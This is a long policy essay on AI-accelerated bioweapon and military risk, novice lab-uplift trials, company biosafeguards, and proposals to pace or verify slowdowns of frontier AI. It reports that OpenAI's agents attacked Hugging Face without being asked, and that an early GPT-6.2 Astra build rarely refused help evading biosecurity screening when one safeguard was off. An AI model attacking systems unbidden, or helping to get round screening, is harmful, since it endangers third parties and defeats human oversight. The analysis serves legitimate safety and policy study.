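The slow physical work that delays new medicines should also delay new weapons. This delay protects people less against an infectious virus than against missiles, because an attacker needs to release the virus only once, while an army has to build a new missile for every target.

### The race between a virus and a vaccine

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but as Chan and colleagues point out, only the virus spreads by itself. Suppose 100 people have caught a new virus, infections double every two weeks, and a vaccine takes 40 weeks to reach the public. If nothing else slows the outbreak, about 105 million people will have been infected by then. If AI saves nine weeks, the number falls to about 4.6 million. AI could therefore help defenders greatly, but the virus would still have the advantage of spreading by itself. If infections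 double every week instead, the virus reaches 100 million people by week 20, and a vaccine in week 31 comes too late for them.

Most of the nine weeks would have to come from testing and production, because AI can't save many weeks on vaccine design, which already takes only a few days. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and spent most of the next eleven months on trials and manufacturing.

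*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post by Stephen Turner, summarises a report from the research organisation RAND that lists three advantages attackers have besides speed. Attacks cost far less than defences. An attacker can pick one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and countless possible variants. An attacker can also fail and try again. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but RAND thinks AI and cheaper technology could erode that advantage.

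Attackers may benefit less than it seems from being able to fail and try again. Each failed attempt uses up time and materials and gives the police another chance to notice. A single lapse by defenders also need not end in catastrophe, because health workers can still contain an outbreak.

Some accounts overstate how much faster attackers can move than defenders. In War on the Rocks, a scientist whose laboratory contributed to Moderna's vaccine writes that adversaries can design and deploy engineered threats in weeks, while traditional countermeasures can take years. But the scientist is arguing for more spending on mRNA vaccines, which are much faster than the traditional kind. The comparison also leaves out the physical experiments an attacker would need to find out whether a new design works.

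### Defences that work against any pathogen

Some defences work before anyone has identified the virus. If each infected person would normally infect two others, masks and clean air that prevent more than half of those infections will make the outbreak shrink. If each would infect five others, the defences have to prevent more than 80%.

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, worked out what the United States would need in three near-worst cases. Against a fast-spreading virus, they recommend stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and equipment to clean the air in essential workplaces. Against one that infects much of the population before anybody has symptoms, they recommend sequencing the genetic material in wastewater from ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers every day. The third case,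 a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment, would require shelters with filtered air and fully enclosed suits, which still need prototypes and testing.

The study concludes that such defences are plausible and that a single government could afford them. But it deliberately assumes that officials act quickly and most people comply, so it is better evidence on whether the equipment could work than on whether people would use it properly.

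Respirators and air filters also give defenders a head start, because a government can buy them years before an attack. Stockpiles of medicine are harder to maintain. Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which makes medical countermeasures and would profit from larger orders, points out that most of the materials have limited shelf lives and that factories have too little capacity to fill sterile vials.

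Defence is often held back more by poor organisation than by a lack of inventions. According to a workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, the technologies for a strong defence are now largely available, but nobody has combined them into a layered system. Faster research would do little to bring them together.

### What AI knows on paper

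Models have done very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in the experts' own specialties.

A model's knowledge is dangerous only if people can use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using large language models (LLMs) with novices using only the internet on biology questions and computing tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though novices using it still got most answers wrong. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

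Written questions also leave out much of the difficulty of laboratory work. For example, a troubleshooting question describes a problem that a novice in a laboratory may not notice.

### What novices achieve in a laboratory

The largest public trial of practical laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests.

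Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, but had to work out for themselves what to use. Only nine people completed the three core tasks. Four of them had AI and five did not:

| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on virology questions | 5% | 28% |
| Average score on questions about human pathogens | 10% | 41% |
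| Succeeded at growing cells in the laboratory | 55% | 69% |
| Completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first two rows come from the written experiment and the others from the laboratory trial, and the two studies had different participants. Even so, the gains from AI were much larger in the written experiment.

Nine successes are too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the study tracked, so AI seems to have helped people get further, though few finished.

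Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a task and find hard to write down. If so, better models might not help much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They found that bad advice from the models was also a cause.

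In one task, people had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. In the AI group, 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%. It originally appeared to be 21% because 56 people seemed to have chosen the right materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

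If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the old mistakes, so the trial probably understates what novices could do with current AI.

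Some of the tacit knowledge that novices lack is also easy to acquire. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but need years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. It argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. The trial gives some reason to doubt that these skills are enough, since more than nine in ten participants had not succeeded after eight weeks. But American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so many people start with more skill than the trial's novices. Automated laboratories, which have already sped up some useful experiments, could also reduce the need for manual skill.

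Greater laboratory skill doesn't increase the danger by the same factor, because most people who acquire it have no wish to harm anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Such outbreaks are very rare, so there is little experience to check this judgement against.

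### How AI companies limit biological help

OpenAI first applied its "High" biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

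Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company gives direct access to the model only to people and organisations it has vetted, and puts biological safeguards on the public version, Claude Fable 5.1.

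The uncertainty about CB-2 matters because Anthropic was already struggling to rule it out in June. It said then that its judgement of Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the September decision, noted the decision's reliance on labour-intensive evaluations. These are hard to repeat for every model, and would become harder to repeat if recursive self-improvement brought new models more often.

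Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. When Claude Fable 5 detects a risky biology question, a less capable model answers instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic made these switches about 85% less frequent in August. Many of the earlier switches had affected ordinary questions about health and education.

Outside testers can find weaknesses before the public does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI had turned off a separate layer of protection. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio also found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models, so this ability has not obviously accelerated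 along with recent AI research.

Known cases of concern involve people with much more training than the trial's novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The announcement does not show that any of them intended to make a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law provides a similar guardrail.

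Company safeguards can't protect against models and biological tools that anyone can download. Guerra of RAND proposes tiered access to the biological data that would be most useful to an attacker, so that legitimate scientists can still use it (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). This could slow research, and it would do little to stop a government that can collect its own data.

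### Why states are a different problem

A state may already have laboratories, materials and experts, so a trial of novices is weak evidence of what it could do. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that also distinguishes states from lone attackers. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other states mostly have to deter a government from using a biological weapon.

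An infectious weapon is a poor choice for many military purposes because it can spread back to the attacker's own people. Better vaccines could weaken this restraint if a government could secretly protect its population before attacking. Defences that protect everyone discourage attacks, because an attack achieves less against a country that can withstand it. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes this form of deterrence as an American strategy.

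### Whether a short lead in AI could decide a war

States pose dangers beyond biological weapons. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could make a modest military lead decisive. Whether it could depends largely on how much of a weapon is software.

Weapons made mostly of metal take a long time to test and produce. The American F-35 fighter entered service in 2015, fourteen years after the government chose its manufacturer. If a new aircraft takes four years to design and ten to test and build, AI that speeds up design tenfold shortens the project only from 14 years to 10.4. A state that gets this AI six months before its rival will have the aircraft less than six months sooner.

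Software gives the leader a much bigger advantage. Suppose a program for controlling drones normally takes a year to write, and soldiers can install it on drones they already have. With the same AI, the leader needs about five weeks for each new version. By the time a rival six months behind finishes its first version, the leader could have finished five. The leader would still have to test whether the new versions worked in battle, and new software would stop helping if the drones' hardware became the limit.

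Even five generations of better software might not be decisive against a state with nuclear weapons. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to find or disable nearly all of those weapons at once, and nobody can fully rehearse such an attack. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it had few at first and could not simply dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

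Faster research on both sides could also favour defenders in the end. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both cases, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. If AI has the same effect as extra investment, attackers might gain first and defenders later. It is hard to say whether real armies' investment is low or high in this sense, and the result may not apply to biological weapons.

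Public evidence of faster weapons research is also thin. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not expect Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to "dramatically accelerate" research in areas such as weapons, energy or robotics. Governments may know more from secret programmes. For *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) held five workshops with experts and produced a list of research questions. They think AI could improve detection and decisions in a crisis but also enable more destabilising weapons.

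### The incentive to act first

Fear of a decisive lead can cause a conflict even if no one would ever have gained that lead. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will soon be able to disarm it, and regards that outcome as a loss of 100. It would accept a loss of up to 20 to prevent this. A war that meant a loss of 90 would make no sense, but sabotage that meant a loss of 5 might seem worthwhile.

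This suggests that the strongest temptation is to take action short of war, such as damaging a rival's data centres. In a 2025 strategy paper cited by Chan and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should expect such sabotage if they try to dominate others through AI. The threat of sabotage might discourage a reckless race. But the victim might mistake sabotage for the start of a larger attack, and the loss would then be far more than 5.

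Rivals are less tempted to act early when physical production is slow, because they have time to respond and can watch it happen. Satellite images can show new factories and test flights, but not whether the AI systems in an existing data centre have started to improve much faster, so a worried government may assume that they have.

Chan and colleagues want governments to share information about incidents, agree to report early signs of rapid AI progress, and study ways to verify agreements. They also suggest that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated AI research. A clear threat can prevent misunderstandings, but a government that makes one may feel obliged to carry it out on poor evidence.

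### Measuring the physical barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the other steps. For biological weapons, the most useful next step would be repeating the laboratory trial with current models and the same harmless virus. A third group could receive complete, correct instructions written by experts. If most of that group still failed, the main barrier would be practical skill, which better advice from AI would not remove. If most succeeded, the main barrier would be the quality of the advice, and it would last only until models could match the experts' instructions.

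The trial would have to be larger, with about 350 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12%. Fewer people would be enough if participants had more time and more of them finished. Separate trials with trained biologists would show whether AI helps people who already have the skills.

Governments could test the other half of the asymmetry by holding a yearly rehearsal of their response to an imaginary virus, recording how long it took to detect the virus, design a vaccine, make a million doses and get respirators to hospital staff. The virus would keep most of its advantage if AI sped up only vaccine design, but that advantage would shrink if production and delivery also became much faster.

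Defence ministries already have the records to do something similar for conventional weapons. They could compare how long new drones, missiles and aircraft spend in design, testing and production before and after engineers began to use AI agents. If total time fell almost as fast as design time, physical work would slow development less than it appears to, and a short lead in AI would be more dangerous.

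## Whether protective technology can be made to come first

Recursive self-improvement could bring forward both an engineered virus and the vaccine against it. Perhaps nobody can prevent either, but the harm depends heavily on which comes first. Governments, companies and funders can try to influence the order by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which researchers call differential technological development.

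### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the speed and order in which technologies develop. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, he wanted to promote research on vaccines, protective equipment and sensors, and to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible.

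Anyone with money can help speed up a vaccine, but delaying a weapon requires power over other people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts that power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which relies mainly on building technology that makes attacks harder, such as vaccines, secure software and systems that clean indoor air. Air filters, for example, protect people without anyone having to decide who may own them.

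Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) apply the idea to AI itself in *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They want to speed up the development of AI tools that help people forecast and reason, tools that help them negotiate and check agreements, and tools that reduce particular risks, such as automated safety research. General progress in AI will eventually make many of these tools possible, but each also needs data, surrounding software, compute and willing users. Preparing these early could make a tool available sooner. When AI is advancing quickly, even a few months could be enough for a tool to arrive before the danger it addresses.

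### Why the order is hard to control

Many technologies are hard to classify as either protective or dangerous. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which then made chatbots far more useful as products and attracted more money to the AI race. Respirators are easier to classify, because they help potential victims much more than attackers.

Competition also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, because using compute for safety leaves less for making models more capable, and customers mostly pay for capability. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they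 continue.

Governments can offset some of this pressure by funding protective technology. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, compute, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product before it is ready. In 2009, donors made such a commitment of $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Those vaccines were already in late development, so the scheme is better evidence that such promises can speed up production than that they can speed up invention.

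The hardest problem for differential development is that AI's abilities tend to rise together. A better training method may improve a model's programming, biology and persuasion all at once, whatever its inventor intended. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt offer the partial answer that defenders can prepare the data and software they need before the next model arrives. But attackers can prepare too, so defenders gain most if they also get the model first or face fewer dangerous AI skills.

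### Removing dangerous skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. However, its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Much of its hacking skill probably came from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

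Moonshot made the model available for anyone to download in November, so an attacker can train it further on the missing material. The omission also makes the model less useful to defenders, such as a hospital testing its own network.

Removing training data may work better for dangers that depend on rare knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered documents on dangerous biology out of the training data for small language models. The models resisted relearning the subject during further training on up to 300 million tokens of it, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the dangerous information when a prompt included it.

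A company can instead leave the skill in the model and choose who gets access first, as Anthropic did when it gave software owners early access to Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. Restricted release helps defenders only if they can finish their work before a similar model becomes public. It therefore suits software better than biology, where making a vaccine may take longer than the head start. The company also has to decide who counts as a defender, and a small clinic is less likely to get early access than a large bank.

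### Making automated research visible

Governments can't respond to an intelligence explosion they don't know about. Because companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, much of the acceleration could happen out of public view. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard figures on the share of AI research that AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and what is holding progress back. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they supervise AI systems that make important research decisions.

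The paper suggests several stronger measures. Outsiders could test a system before a company uses it for its own research, or work inside the company permanently, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants. Permanent access matters because an audit can be out of date by the time it is finished. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a company would make as much progress in those eleven weeks as it now makes in about two years.

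In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), AI policy writer Anton Leicht warns that if AI systems built successive generations very quickly, even evaluators inside a company might not understand what was happening. They could still notice that research had sped up, which might be enough to trigger a response.

Somebody has to prepare that response in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how fast capabilities may grow, isolated computer networks for risky tests, and procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. They also note that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favourite, so Buterin's worry about central control applies to these measures too.

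### Slowing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two new reasons: AI was doing enough of the research to make progress drastically faster, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

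Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. ABC News reports that Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. Common limits are harder to arrange because American competition law may forbid rivals from coordinating without a government waiver.

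Slowing AI puts protection first only if the protection depends less on AI progress than the danger does. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away and the defence against it will take 18 months, leaving people exposed for six months. If AI progress slows to two-thirds of its current speed, the danger arrives after 18 months. A defence that needs only factories and trained staff is then ready in time. But if half of the defence's 18 months is spent waiting for better AI, the defence now takes 22.5 months, and people are still exposed for four and a half months. A slowdown therefore helps most with protection whose speed depends on people or physical processes, such as installing patches, producing vaccines and passing laws.

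Leicht distinguishes direct limits on speed, safety tests that a developer must pass before continuing, and limits on inputs such as compute. He thinks companies could easily get round input limits. For example, a rule might restrict compute for research but not for running models, even though AI systems can do research when they are run. Safety tests must recognise a dangerous system, and trial and error helps less with this than with any other part of safety research. A direct speed limit needs a reliable measure of speed, but reasonable analyses of Anthropic's recent scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace.

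### A 14-day wait

A waiting period avoids the need to measure speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits as one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future AI more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

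In the meantime, Anthropic can keep using its previous model. If the new one would make research 1.5 times as fast, going without it for 14 days sets the company back less than five days. A 90-day wait would set it back 30 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and wants AI development to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude follow once the self-improvement loop takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then delay progress by four weeks, and six of 90 days by about six months, both well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

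The wait would matter more in an intelligence explosion. If each new model made research ten times as fast as the last, nearly all of the 14 days would be lost time for the company. A waiting period also sets a minimum generation time, which rules out the mathematical singularity that Toby Ord describes. The self-improvement loop could run only about four times a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 times with a 14-day wait. The rule would need a good definition of a new model, though, because a developer might otherwise avoid the wait by improving an existing model in many small steps.

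Anthropic has also delayed the start of the main training run for its next model until at least January (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay is about six weeks and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. For now, the delay is probably a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait. How much the delay helps depends on what those employees achieve.

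### Whether anyone could verify a pause

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. Nobody can yet verify such a slowdown or pause, so for now the offer requires nothing of Anthropic. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he still wants to slow it down.

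A pause in AI development would be harder to verify than the destruction of missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, and each let the other's inspectors check. Missiles are distinctive objects with one purpose, but the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, and the data centre looks no different from outside. Anthropic adds that developers would have an enormous incentive to cheat, because whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

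Partial solutions exist as proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. In January 2025, Buterin suggested a blunter emergency measure, in which large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies approved them every week. Approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could use it to favour one company. Withholding approval could reduce the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, but it would also shut down much useful AI. Manufacturers would first have to build the mechanism into their chips.

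Verification also needs governments that want it. In early October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His administration has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not show whether either country had slowed down.

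The United States might benefit from slowing its AI development even if no other country agrees to do the same. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that this would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. The argument is sound to the extent that China's progress depends on copying, but the United States would lose its lead to the extent that China relies on its own research.

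### What slowing down would cost

If AI is going to prevent a large share of deaths, more people will die the longer it is delayed. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI eventually prevents 95% of those deaths, as Amodei hopes, a one-year delay would mean about 9.5 million more deaths. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

This is a serious loss, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Even if the delay caused as many deaths as the world now has in a year from all causes, about 60 million, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller than that should oppose a slowdown, but Christiano and Amodei think it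 is much larger. Slowing frontier AI also need not delay medicine by the same amount, because drug trials already under way would continue and hospitals could go on adopting existing models.

The stronger objection is that slowing down might increase the danger. If the leading companies stopped for six weeks while everyone else continued, they would lose about a third of their four-month lead over the best downloadable models. Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if all it did was let the least careful developers catch up. Leicht thinks halting and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

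But he supports preparing to slow down, partly for the industry's sake. He expects that if progress frightens politicians before anyone has designed a careful way to slow it, they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

### What is law in December 2026

No American federal law limits how fast companies may automate AI research. California and New York have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the most capable models. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which figures to report.

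The White House has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

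Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Transformer reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, even the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding safety standards. The table lists them after the existing laws and voluntary measures:

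| Measure | Status | Main effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California and New York | Law | Safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Law | Risk assessment for the most capable models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary | Delay before a new model helps to improve later ones |
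| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations and a government power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability and possible limits on capability growth |

The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the speed limit Amodei wants, but it has only one Republican backer and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI kept advancing at twice its earlier pace, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years.
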